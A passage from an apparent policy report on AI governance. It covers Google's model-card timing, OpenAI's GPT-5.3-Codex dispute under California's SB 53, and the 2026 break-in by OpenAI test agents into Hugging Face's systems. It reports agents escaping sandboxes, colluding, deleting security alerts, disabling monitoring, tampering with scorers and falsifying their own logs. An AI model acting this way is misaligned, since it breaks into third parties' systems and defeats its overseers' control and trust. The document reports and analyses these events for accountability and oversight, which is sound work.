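These dates make it hard to check whether Google was on time. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) is dated only by month. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026, with restricted access at first, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks*. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists Argon's card under 13 October, but that is the date of an update, and an earlier version may have appeared at the launch. PauseAI could reconstruct what happened in April 2025 because the Internet Archive, a nonprofit library of old web pages, had saved both versions of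 the Gemini 2.5 Pro card. Google could make its timing easier to check by listing each card's first publication date beside the date of its latest update.

Google released four of its smaller Flash models in 106 days, Shao reported in September (*Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days*, 2026). Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini 3.7 Flash* refers readers to *Gemini 3.6 Flash* for acceptable uses, and that card refers them to the one for 3.5 Flash. This avoids repetition when the models are similar, but readers have to open three documents to find the acceptable uses of 3.7 Flash. In 2025, Bankston had worried that reporting "once per model family" would leave specialised versions without their own safety results, even though they can behave very differently from the original.

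Google's practice improved between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, but public pressure is only one possible cause. Google told Fortune on 2 April, a week before the magazine published a critical article, that a report was coming, and in its 16 April model card it promised dangerous-capability results "soon". The card and the report with those results might therefore have appeared at about the same time without the criticism. New laws are at least as plausible a cause of the improvement. Before Gemini 3 Pro came out, the EU's duties for general-purpose models had taken effect and California had passed its frontier AI law. The Gemini 3 Pro report also refers to "systemic risk", a term from the EU's AI Act.

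There is better evidence that pressure produced the August disclosure. Google had declined for almost five months to say who had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro. No law required it to tell TIME, but it did so when the magazine was about to publish accusations by 60 lawmakers.

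## OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex and California's frontier AI law

Nobody could legally enforce the promises Google made in Seoul, but California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, lets the state enforce a developer's own safety framework. The law faced an early test within six weeks, when the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February without safeguards that the company's framework required. Anyone could check the accusation against two documents that OpenAI had written and published.

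### A law that enforces a company's own plan

SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to the law firm O'Melveny. It places its heaviest duties on large developers such as OpenAI. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the safeguards it applies when a model reaches them, and the risk that a model used inside the company will evade human oversight.

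The company, not the state, sets the thresholds and chooses the safeguards, and it must then follow the framework it wrote. It may change the framework, even to weaken it, but must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change.

By the time a large developer releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results, the role of outside evaluators and the other steps it took to follow its framework. Google would probably have broken this rule with Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose first model card came 22 days after the release.

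The law also bars materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or whether a large developer is following its framework. Under the law, a catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. A company doesn't break this rule if its statement was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances.

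Penalties run up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for them, so The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI publicly but could not sue it under SB 53. Legislators originally proposed a maximum of $10 million. They lowered it in late amendments that also added the good-faith exception, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

SB 53 lets companies redact trade secrets and details whose publication would endanger security. They must explain each redaction as far as they can and keep the full text for five years, so an investigator could still ask for it. The law also requires some confidential filings to a state office.

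### The High rating and the missing safeguards

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two danger levels, High and Critical. A model is High in cybersecurity if it removes the bottlenecks that stop attackers from working at scale, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity (*GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, 2026).

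GPT-5.3-Codex passed OpenAI's thresholds on all three of its hacking tests. In one test, which involved attacks on simulated networks, it solved 12 of 15 scenarios, compared with eight for its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI counted a scenario as solved if the model succeeded at least once in 16 attempts. The company wasn't certain that the model had High capability but couldn't rule it out, so it applied the rating as a precaution. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, was less guarded. Fortune (2026) reported that he posted that this was the first model that "hits 'high'".

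The rating triggered several requirements. OpenAI described at length how it would stop criminals from misusing the model through refusal training, automated monitoring and identity checks for some users. But the framework also lists safeguards against misalignment, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions, perhaps by deceiving its overseers or sabotaging research. The Midas Project said these safeguards were missing.

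OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with SB 53 (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). OpenAI argued that the extra safeguards apply only when a model also has long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over extended periods, which GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown. It had already said in the system card that it had "recently realized" its framework was ambiguous on this point and would clarify its intended meaning in future versions. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him.

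OpenAI had time to fix the wording. In the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max system card, published in November 2025, it predicted that its models would cross the High threshold for cybersecurity "in the near future".

### Two readings of one table

The disputed rule is in a table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which describes the risks of each capability in one column and lists the safeguards in the next. For High cyber capability, one risk is that criminals could automate and scale up their attacks. The other is that a model able to bypass OpenAI's sandboxing or monitoring could, "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, undermine the company's control of every other risk. The safeguards column requires protection against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment" but doesn't mention autonomy.

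Suppose a building firm has a similar table. It lists the risk that a crane could topple in a strong wind, and the safeguard "anchor the crane". Most people would conclude that workers must anchor the crane in all weather, because the wind is the reason for the rule and not a limit on when it applies. But a site manager could object that anchoring is pointless for a crane inside a warehouse. OpenAI was in effect making the site manager's argument, that the safeguard wasn't needed because the risk behind it was absent.

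Parts of the framework support OpenAI. The column heading describes the safeguards as "risk-specific", and OpenAI's procedure for choosing them starts by identifying the plausible ways a deployment could cause severe harm. If a model can't act alone for long, the second danger may not be plausible.

A second table, which covers long-range autonomy, offers support to both sides. It requires a misalignment report "if a model has High or Critical capabilities" in any category that OpenAI tracks. If this applied to all models, OpenAI would have to produce a report for every model rated High in biology, even though the main table requires no misalignment safeguards in biology. The rule therefore makes more sense if it covers only models with long-range autonomy. But in that case, the separate requirement for cybersecurity would add little unless it also applied to models without long-range autonomy.

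The framework's appendix is the best evidence against OpenAI. It lists five claims the company can use to show that a misaligned model won't cause severe harm. One is that the model lacks autonomous capability, and the appendix suggests testing long-range autonomy to support it. A lack of autonomy is therefore one way to meet the requirement, but OpenAI would still have to prove it in a Safeguards Report, the internal document in which it justifies its protections.

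| | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | System card, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| When OpenAI needs misalignment safeguards | For large-scale internal use of a model with High cyber capability | Only if the model also has long-range autonomy |
| How it can show that a model lacks autonomy | Tests of long-range autonomy | Proxy tests, because it had no robust ones |
| Monitoring of internal use | Should detect and prevent harm, if OpenAI relies on it | Reviewed activity afterwards, and was not adequate for a Safeguards Report |

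The Midas Project reads the text as requiring OpenAI to show that the model lacked autonomy before using it widely inside the company. OpenAI reads it as requiring the report only if the company found that the model was autonomous. The Midas Project's reading fits the text better, though a court could reasonably accept OpenAI's.

### Why outsiders could not settle the facts

OpenAI's reading protects the company only if GPT-5.3-Codex really lacked long-range autonomy. The framework defines such autonomy as the ability to carry out, without human direction, a long sequence of actions sufficient for something like a cyberattack, including tricking people when the attack requires it.

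OpenAI had no robust test for autonomy and no firm threshold. It relied on proxy tests, which measure something related, and on the judgement of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group. The system card names one proxy, TerminalBench, in which models complete tasks by typing commands into a computer. But its passage on autonomy gives neither the model's score nor the score that would have changed OpenAI's conclusion, so readers had no calculation to check and could not have proved OpenAI wrong by its own standard.

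The other evidence in the card is mixed. The security firm Irregular gave the model a set of attacks that required planning over several stages. The model solved none of them, which supports OpenAI. But OpenAI also wrote that the simulated network attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model kept making progress on difficult hacking tasks after tens of hours. In one scenario, the model set off security alerts, found a key in a log file, used it to get into the monitoring system and deleted the alerts.

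Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave GPT-5.3-Codex 0.88 out of 1 for its ability to sabotage AI research, compared with 0.66 for GPT-5.2-Codex. Apollo warned that such gains could weaken safety arguments that depend on a model being unable to do something. OpenAI had made this kind of argument about autonomy. However, Apollo's tasks were short and instructed the model to commit sabotage, so they don't show that the model could carry out a long plan of its own. Apollo also found that the model rarely deceived people.

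According to Nolan, the Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. This is a reason for doubt, but completing a long programming task is not the same as running a cyberattack.

OpenAI was also cautious about uncertainty over the model's cyber abilities but not over its autonomy. It rated the model High because it could not rule out that the model could automate "end-to-end operations" or the discovery and use of software flaws. The first ability overlaps heavily with long-range autonomy, yet for autonomy OpenAI treated a lack of evidence as enough to avoid the safeguards. Both judgements could be right, since a model might find software flaws without being able to run an attack alone. But if OpenAI had applied the same caution to both, it would have treated the model as autonomous until it had a better test.

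An investigator could learn much more than a reader of the system card. OpenAI promises in its framework to document the Safety Advisory Group's decisions and reasoning, so there should be a record of the proxy scores and of how the experts interpreted them. The investigator could also ask how widely OpenAI's staff were using the model, because the framework doesn't define "large-scale".

### What the attorney general could allege

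The most direct charge would be that OpenAI failed to comply with its framework. The good-faith exception wouldn't apply to that charge, because it covers only false or misleading statements. A court would have to decide which reading is correct, and perhaps whether the Preparedness Framework was the document that SB 53 made binding. Neither the system card nor Nolan's report identifies the framework that OpenAI had designated under the law in February.

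A second charge could concern the system card's introduction, where OpenAI wrote that the High rating was "activating the associated safeguards". Someone who read only the introduction might assume that OpenAI had applied every safeguard in the table. OpenAI could answer that it sincerely believed its position and explained it later in the system card, and the good-faith exception would probably protect the company.

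The attorney general could also argue that OpenAI's note about ambiguity changed the framework. If the change was material, OpenAI had until 7 March to publish a modified framework and a justification, but no deadline applied if the note only clarified the existing meaning. Without some limit on such notes, a company could avoid an inconvenient rule by claiming it was ambiguous.

OpenAI could also defend itself by pointing to the discretion its framework gives it. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes all the final decisions and can accept "any residual risks". *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) argued before SB 53 took effect that the framework didn't guarantee any safety practice. If a court agreed, it would be very hard to prove that OpenAI had broken the framework. But the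 table uses the word "require", and discretion to accept the risk that remains after safeguards doesn't obviously include discretion to omit the safeguards.

The attorney general's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but could not confirm or deny an investigation. Prosecutors often have good reasons for secrecy, since they may need to protect evidence and shouldn't damage a company with an unproven accusation. But secrecy also keeps the public from knowing whether prosecutors are investigating a complaint or ignoring it.

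The dispute returned in July, after two later OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, reports that Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, said these models clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were. After the break-in, OpenAI could no longer use its February defence for its newest models, although the incident doesn't prove that GPT-5.3-Codex had the same ability in February. Nolan's July article mentions no action by the attorney general, but an investigation could have been under way in private.

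### Private lawsuits over safety statements

Only the attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, but people can sue companies under older laws, and a published safety document could help them. In a consumer-protection case, a customer could argue that the document was misleading and cost them money. In a product-liability or negligence case, an injured person could use it as evidence that the company foresaw a danger and knew of a safeguard, even if they had not read the document before the injury.

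A Codex subscriber would have a weak consumer claim over the missing safeguards, because those safeguards concern OpenAI's internal use of the model and the subscriber would struggle to show a loss. A business attacked by a model that had escaped from OpenAI would have a stronger case. It could point to the framework, where OpenAI had already described in April 2025 the danger of models bypassing its sandboxing, and to the system card, where OpenAI acknowledged that its monitoring could not prevent harm. The business would still have to prove that better safeguards would have stopped the attack.

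A frank system card could hurt the company that publishes it more than an evasive one would. SB 53 bars a company from misleading readers about its safeguards, but a company can often comply by giving less detail. OpenAI's admission that it had no robust test of autonomy gave its critics one of their best arguments.

### The framework that replaced it in law

On 28 May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), to meet its duties under SB 53 and the EU's code of practice. OpenAI names it as its framework under the Californian law and keeps the Preparedness Framework for its own approach to the most serious risks, including practices that "go beyond current legal requirements".

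The new document has three tiers of cyber risk. Tier 2 repeats much of the old definition of High but does not require specific safeguards. Instead, OpenAI promises to apply "appropriate" measures and not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is above an acceptable level. OpenAI also sets out tiers for loss of control, based partly on how well a model can deceive people and work alone, but describes most of them as exploratory.

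If OpenAI released a model like GPT-5.3-Codex under this document, the Midas Project could not make the same complaint, because the document does not link dangerous hacking ability to safeguards against misalignment. A critic would have to show that OpenAI's measures were not appropriate, which is much harder than showing that a listed safeguard was missing.

OpenAI's actual safeguards became stronger over the same period. On 20 July, it disclosed in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that its tests had missed new kinds of failure in a model built for long tasks, and that it had paused internal access to the model. In August, it was preparing another version of the Preparedness Framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Its new monitoring has a computing overhead of about 20%, according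 to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI rated a model Critical for the first time on 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, which still linked to the company's page on the April 2025 framework.

By November, OpenAI was monitoring all internal deployments in which models use tools and had introduced safety cases, according to its report *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). These measures are close to what the Midas Project had asked for in February. OpenAI attributes them to the Hugging Face break-in, and there is little sign that the legal complaint led to them.

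### Why a company might promise less

When a law requires a company to keep its promises but doesn't specify what it must promise, vague promises are the safest for the company. If a company promises that "outside testers will attack our monitoring system before staff use the model", an outsider can check by asking who the testers were and when they worked. If it promises only that "we will apply appropriate safeguards", people will have to argue about what "appropriate" means.

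xAI showed the cost of being precise. In August 2025 it promised not to deploy any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that had lied 71.9% of the time, and argued that the limit didn't apply to coding models, according to Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. Because xAI had published a number, anyone could see the conflict.

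Anthropic wrote a separate document for SB 53 before OpenAI did. Gallagher reports that it did so shortly before the law took effect, and that the document defined risk tiers but attached no binding safeguards to them. Anthropic's more detailed voluntary policy, which it rewrote in February 2026, remained outside the law's scope. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, OpenAI's accuser, but the text of OpenAI's May document supports her account of how such frameworks are changing.

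Fear of fines can't fully explain this, because the maximum penalty is small compared with the sales a company could lose by delaying a release. Companies may worry more about bad publicity, or about giving evidence to people who sue them. The explanation may also be innocent, since a single document that follows the lists in Californian and European law is easier for regulators to check.

Strict rules can also distort a company's tests. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, wrote that it had created "enormous" pressure to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities, though he didn't believe Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions as a result. OpenAI faced similar pressure in February, since a finding of long-range autonomy would have required safeguards it didn't yet have.

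The binding text still gave OpenAI's critics more to work with than Google's critics had in 2025. OpenAI published its system card on release day and within days explained how it interpreted its own rule and what kind of evidence it relied on. Google took five months to say who had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro. The Midas Project could also point to a specific legal duty and an official with the power to enforce it.

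Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, argues that SB 53's flexibility is a strength because the technology changes too fast for legislators to set good standards. Gallagher accepts that legislators shouldn't write the technical details, but doesn't want the companies to write them either. She compares AI with accounting, where an independent board sets the rules and a federal regulator oversees the board.

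A smaller reform would have prevented most of the Codex dispute. California could require each framework to specify, for every threshold, the safeguard it triggers and the test for whether a model has reached it. OpenAI would then have had to state in advance whether autonomy mattered and how the company would measure it. Companies could still set their thresholds so high that no model reached them, so the state would also need a minimum standard for thresholds.

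## The Hugging Face break-in and the reports that followed

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a model-sharing site. Hugging Face had its own records and could publish them without OpenAI's permission, whereas the Codex dispute had been based on OpenAI's documents.

### The victim's notice

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | An alert leads OpenAI's staff to agents misusing an internal service during a hacking test; they let the test continue |
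| 5 July | OpenAI discovers that agents have taken administrator control of the service and shuts it down |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a security incident |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the incident to its own agents and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |
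| 3 August | The attorneys general of 15 states write to OpenAI |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report, and METR publishes an outside investigation |

OpenAI says in its technical report that Hugging Face's notice helped it discover what its agents had done. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. Two days later an internal alert revealed unexpected behaviour in a test, with no sign of a link to Hugging Face. On 20 July OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored outside the company, and asked about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to the attack.

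OpenAI might have made the connection without the notice, since the credentials gave it a reason to call. But it could hardly have stayed silent after the notice, because Hugging Face had already announced the attack and reported it to the FBI. Hugging Face later published its own reconstruction of about 17,600 actions, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, so readers didn't have to rely on OpenAI to learn what had happened inside Hugging Face's systems.

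### Six days inside OpenAI

The outside investigation was small. METR sent two employees and contracted a third investigator from Redwood Research, another AI safety group. The three spent six days at OpenAI and spoke in some depth with nine of its researchers, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

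OpenAI had planned a two-day visit and supplied about 285 transcripts of agents' work, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. In its draft reports, METR questioned how OpenAI had put the data together and pointed out gaps. OpenAI then invited the team back twice and supplied more transcripts, bringing the total to about 1,300. To check how complete they were, METR randomly picked 100 messages that the agents had sent one another and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. It concluded that the agents in its transcripts had written well over 95% of the relevant messages.

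METR found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack.

METR also disagreed with OpenAI about the agents' motive. OpenAI wrote that the agents had wanted to cheat by finding the solutions to their test. METR found that they mostly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Many had received tasks that were impossible to solve in the required way, so an answer key would not have helped them. Like OpenAI, Hugging Face's investigators thought the agents were after test materials and solutions, but METR was better placed to judge because it could read the agents' reasoning. The motive matters for prevention because hiding answer keys better won't stop agents that want to tamper with the scoring.

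METR also reported that agents had worked out how to falsify the record of their own actions. At least 96 of its transcripts, about 7%, contained false entries. The entries METR found were small, obvious experiments, but it couldn't rule out that it had missed subtler ones. Investigators of later incidents may have to check whether the agents have altered the evidence.

METR's own analysis had a related weakness. Three people had more than a thousand very long transcripts to analyze, too many to read themselves, so they delegated much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR found that the model made errors and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. METR saw no specific case in which the model lied, but wasn't confident it would have noticed one.

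The access METR got can be compared with its July proposal for independent investigations, as The Decoder summarised it:

| What METR said investigators need | What it had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model behind about 95% of the agents |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments to reconstruct events | About 1,300 transcripts, most with small parts missing |
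| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar incidents | None, because the causes in training were outside the agreed scope |

OpenAI also limited what METR could investigate and publish. It chose the dates the investigation would cover and could redact any non-public information. METR's private report to OpenAI quoted the agents' written reasoning more than 100 times, but OpenAI allowed only 30 direct quotations in the public version. METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where noted in the text. One marked redaction concerned how OpenAI had trained and used the main model. Outsiders would need that information to judge whether similar models were likely to behave the same way.

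A commenter on the LessWrong version of METR's report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, criticised OpenAI for demanding restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted outside investigators to have the same access and editorial freedom as the US agency that investigates plane crashes, and suggested that the law might have to require this for serious incidents.

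The most damaging facts about OpenAI's management came from its own report, which disclosed that staff had seen agents communicating and reaching the internet without permission in May, and had let the test continue on 27 June. METR could not investigate these decisions because its agreement excluded OpenAI's safeguards and response. It also hadn't seen OpenAI's report before publication. A LessWrong post, *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, complained that the report included almost no direct quotations from OpenAI's models or employees. Readers therefore had only OpenAI's account of the circumstances in which on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

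### Why California's reporting duty reportedly did not apply

SB 53's duty to report critical safety incidents depends largely on the harm done. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, explains that companies generally have 15 days to report unauthorised access or a loss of control that leads to injuries or damage, but only 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

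A company that has to clean up after a break-in has suffered damage in the ordinary sense, so this summary alone doesn't settle whether OpenAI had to report the break-in. But Politico reported that it fell outside the law's disclosure and enforcement rules, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The law's requirement to publish a risk summary with each new model didn't apply either, because OpenAI never intended to release the research model that drove the attack.

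On 21 August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor them for "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise confidential information. OpenAI also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development. It had lobbied against SB 53 the year before, and The Next Web describes it as the first major AI lab to ask for changes to the law. On 3 August Hugging Face's chief executive had called for a law requiring AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents.

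The proposal would cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face. It would probably not cover the agents' takeover of OpenAI's internal service before 5 July, because OpenAI was not a third party. A regulator would still have wanted to know about it, because it came before any harm to outsiders. A regulator also learns nothing from a developer's monitoring unless the developer has to report what it finds.

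Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the extra costs could create a "moat" around OpenAI if the rules came to cover smaller developers. OpenAI made a similar argument in 2025, when it warned California's governor about compliance costs for young companies. Kimura accepted that more capable models may need such protections. A rule could still be good even if it helps OpenAI commercially, and the state could limit the harm to competition by keeping its $500 million revenue threshold.

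OpenAI made its request in the last days of the legislative session, and Politico wrote that it was unclear whether the changes could pass in time. The state was still recommending further AI legislation in November.

### From a letter to a lawsuit

The attorneys general who wrote to OpenAI on 3 August relied only on public information: OpenAI's first announcement, Hugging Face's technical account and press reports based partly on unnamed sources (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). They repeated the theory that the agents were trying to steal an answer key, because METR's findings were still three weeks away.

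The attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve 11 categories of records, protect whistleblowers and stop running this kind of hacking test until it could show that it could do so safely. The letter itself couldn't enforce these demands, but the attorneys general warned that a court could punish OpenAI for losing evidence if a lawsuit followed, which gave the demand to keep records some legal weight. That demand also covered records of earlier intrusions and internal warnings, which OpenAI might never have published.

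California wasn't among the 15 states. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena on 1 October (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued OpenAI on 16 November.

The investigation produced information that OpenAI had not disclosed voluntarily. In the complaint, Bonta says OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. By then, OpenAI had publicly reported 27 such incidents. The higher figure isn't a count of successful attacks, and the gap may partly reflect different ways of counting. Still, the public couldn't have worked out the higher figure from what OpenAI had published.

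Bonta sued under two laws that were not written for AI. The state's Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and he alleges that OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its work and let agents enter other people's systems without permission. Public nuisance law covers conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people, and he argues that the possible harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

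OpenAI's safety promises are part of the deception alleged in California's lawsuit. Bonta says the company assured the public that it tested models under strict controls and constant oversight, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI's later admissions are also evidence against it. Bonta cites, for example, its October disclosure that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

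The civil penalties may be small. Bonta wants $2,500 from each of two named defendants for every violation. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each by both defendants, the total would be:

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

A court could count more violations, perhaps one for each misleading statement. But the other remedies Bonta wants could hurt OpenAI far more. He has asked the court to make the company give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and to order it to change its practices. Such an order could require OpenAI to keep safeguards it can now drop at any time.

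OpenAI replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out" one company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Anthropic and Meta have disclosed break-ins by their own systems. OpenAI says it has cooperated with Bonta's investigation, while Bonta accuses it of stonewalling, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). Outsiders can't judge who is right without seeing what investigators requested and received. The latest coverage, Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety*, dates from late November and mentions no ruling.

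### The promises in the 2025 restructuring

California also has power over OpenAI that doesn't depend on SB 53. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. It made 20 concessions to persuade the attorneys general of California and Delaware to allow this, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that considers the restructuring a major loss for the public.

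The company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits, when they decide on safety and security. A Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit's board oversees how the company develops and releases models, and can require safeguards and halt a release. The company must also publish a yearly report on its progress towards its mission.

These promises cover the decisions that SB 53 reportedly missed. OpenAI made a decision about safety when it resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, two days after finding that agents had taken over an internal service. An attorney general could ask three questions whose answers are not public: who made the decision, whether the committee knew, and whether commercial pressure played any part.

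The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in court that it had formally requested delays to models twice and that its requests for more information had delayed others. However, its members work part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had staff dedicated to overseeing the company. Without such staff, the committee would depend on the company to tell it about a problem like the one on 27 June.

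Bonta's two claims rest on other laws, though he named both the company and the nonprofit, OpenAI Foundation, as defendants. The restructuring agreements may be more useful for getting answers than money. The group wants OpenAI to disclose in its first yearly report when the committee learned of the warning signs and what it did about them.

### The Senate, the FTC and the press

Federal agencies have been slower to act publicly. A senior official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other labs over dangers to consumers. Reuters' *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks* describes the investigation as the first official US enforcement action to look into rogue AI agents. The FTC can demand records and sue companies over unfair or deceptive practices.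 Because its investigation covers the whole industry, it could address OpenAI's complaint that California has singled it out.

The US Senate can use its inquiry to question the company, and the inquiry can lead to new legislation, but the Senate can't fine anyone. Neither inquiry appears to have published any findings by early December.

Much of the information the first officials relied on came from journalists. The 15 attorneys general quoted reports that agents had left notes on how to escape OpenAI's restrictions, and that OpenAI's staff struggled to keep up with several fast-moving tests at once. When the technical reports came out, Axios put the missed warnings in its headline, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The same day, Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, drew attention to what OpenAI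 still hadn't disclosed. Because reporters already knew what to look for, a long technical document reached the public quickly.

### What OpenAI chose and what others imposed

| Consequence in 2026 | Who decided |
|---|---|
| 20 July: stop the hacking test and begin containment | OpenAI |
| 25 July: stop all training and use of the main model involved | OpenAI |
| August: pause some training for two weeks, hold back the largest run until 28 August and start rewriting safety rules | OpenAI |
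| 3 August: face a formal demand to preserve records | 15 state attorneys general |
| 1 October: receive a subpoena | California's attorney general |
| 6 October: face a parliamentary hearing | Australia's parliament |
| 16 November: face a lawsuit | California's attorney general |

Nobody outside OpenAI had yet made it pay a penalty or change a safeguard. OpenAI voluntarily took all the measures that directly affected its models. It stopped the test before telling the public anything, and two weeks before the attorneys general asked it to stop such tests. Public disclosure therefore can't have caused that decision, although Hugging Face's notice and answers helped OpenAI understand how serious the problem was.

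The later measures are harder to explain. OpenAI's response to an incident in early July is a rough comparison. After agents compromised an internal service, OpenAI fixed some weaknesses and resumed testing within two days, and nobody outside knew. After the break-in became public, it kept the hacking test disabled, shut down a whole family of models and slowed other training for weeks. Publicity probably contributed to the difference. But the break-in was also much worse, since it had a victim, so OpenAI might have reacted strongly even if it had stayed private.

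The August pause had another possible cause. OpenAI had found that its next model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities, and it cited both this and the break-in when it announced new safeguards. The Next Web reports a more cynical explanation from Pranav Dixit of Business Insider, that OpenAI could advertise how good its models were at hacking and take credit for slowing them down. But the pause also delayed work on models that OpenAI meant to sell.

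According to California's complaint, an agent escaped its test environment again on 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened security. OpenAI detected the escape within minutes, but the training run continued for another two hours before human reviewers stepped in. If the complaint is correct, a court-ordered deadline for stopping a run could add something to OpenAI's voluntary measures.

Disclosure contributed much more clearly to the legal consequences. The attorneys general based their letter on public information, and California used OpenAI's own reports in its complaint. A frank incident report, like a frank system card, can therefore hurt the company that publishes it. METR admitted that its worry about discouraging companies from inviting outside investigators had influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions, although it stands by its conclusions. But silence is also risky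 for a developer if a victim can publish the facts first or investigators can ask for the full count.

### The Australian Medicare case

OpenAI acted more slowly in a case involving Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It learned in August that its agents had gained access to Medicare, told the Australian government on 10 September and faced a parliamentary hearing on 6 October. In California's complaint, Bonta says OpenAI's models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites in June. If that included the Medicare access, OpenAI told the government more than two months after it happened.

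OpenAI told both Hugging Face and the public within about a day of making the connection. In the Australian case, it waited at least ten days after learning of the access, and possibly as long as 40. The delay may have been innocent, since OpenAI was searching the records of a huge number of past runs and may have needed time to confirm what it had found. But it was also under less pressure, because no victim had announced an attack and started comparing evidence with OpenAI.

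A victim can force a quick disclosure only if it notices the intrusion. Hugging Face had a security team that could detect the attack and reconstruct it step by step. Many organisations have no such team, and an agent that only reads data may leave them little to notice. They depend on the developer to tell them, and SB 53's reporting duty wouldn't necessarily help, because it requires the developer to report to a Californian office, not to the victim.

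Australia's parliament responded quickly, holding a hearing 26 days after OpenAI told the government. California took almost four months to sue after OpenAI's first public statement. A hearing can't impose a fine, but it makes a company answer questions in public, which the British lawmakers' letter to Google could not do.

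## Reports that go to regulators and auditors

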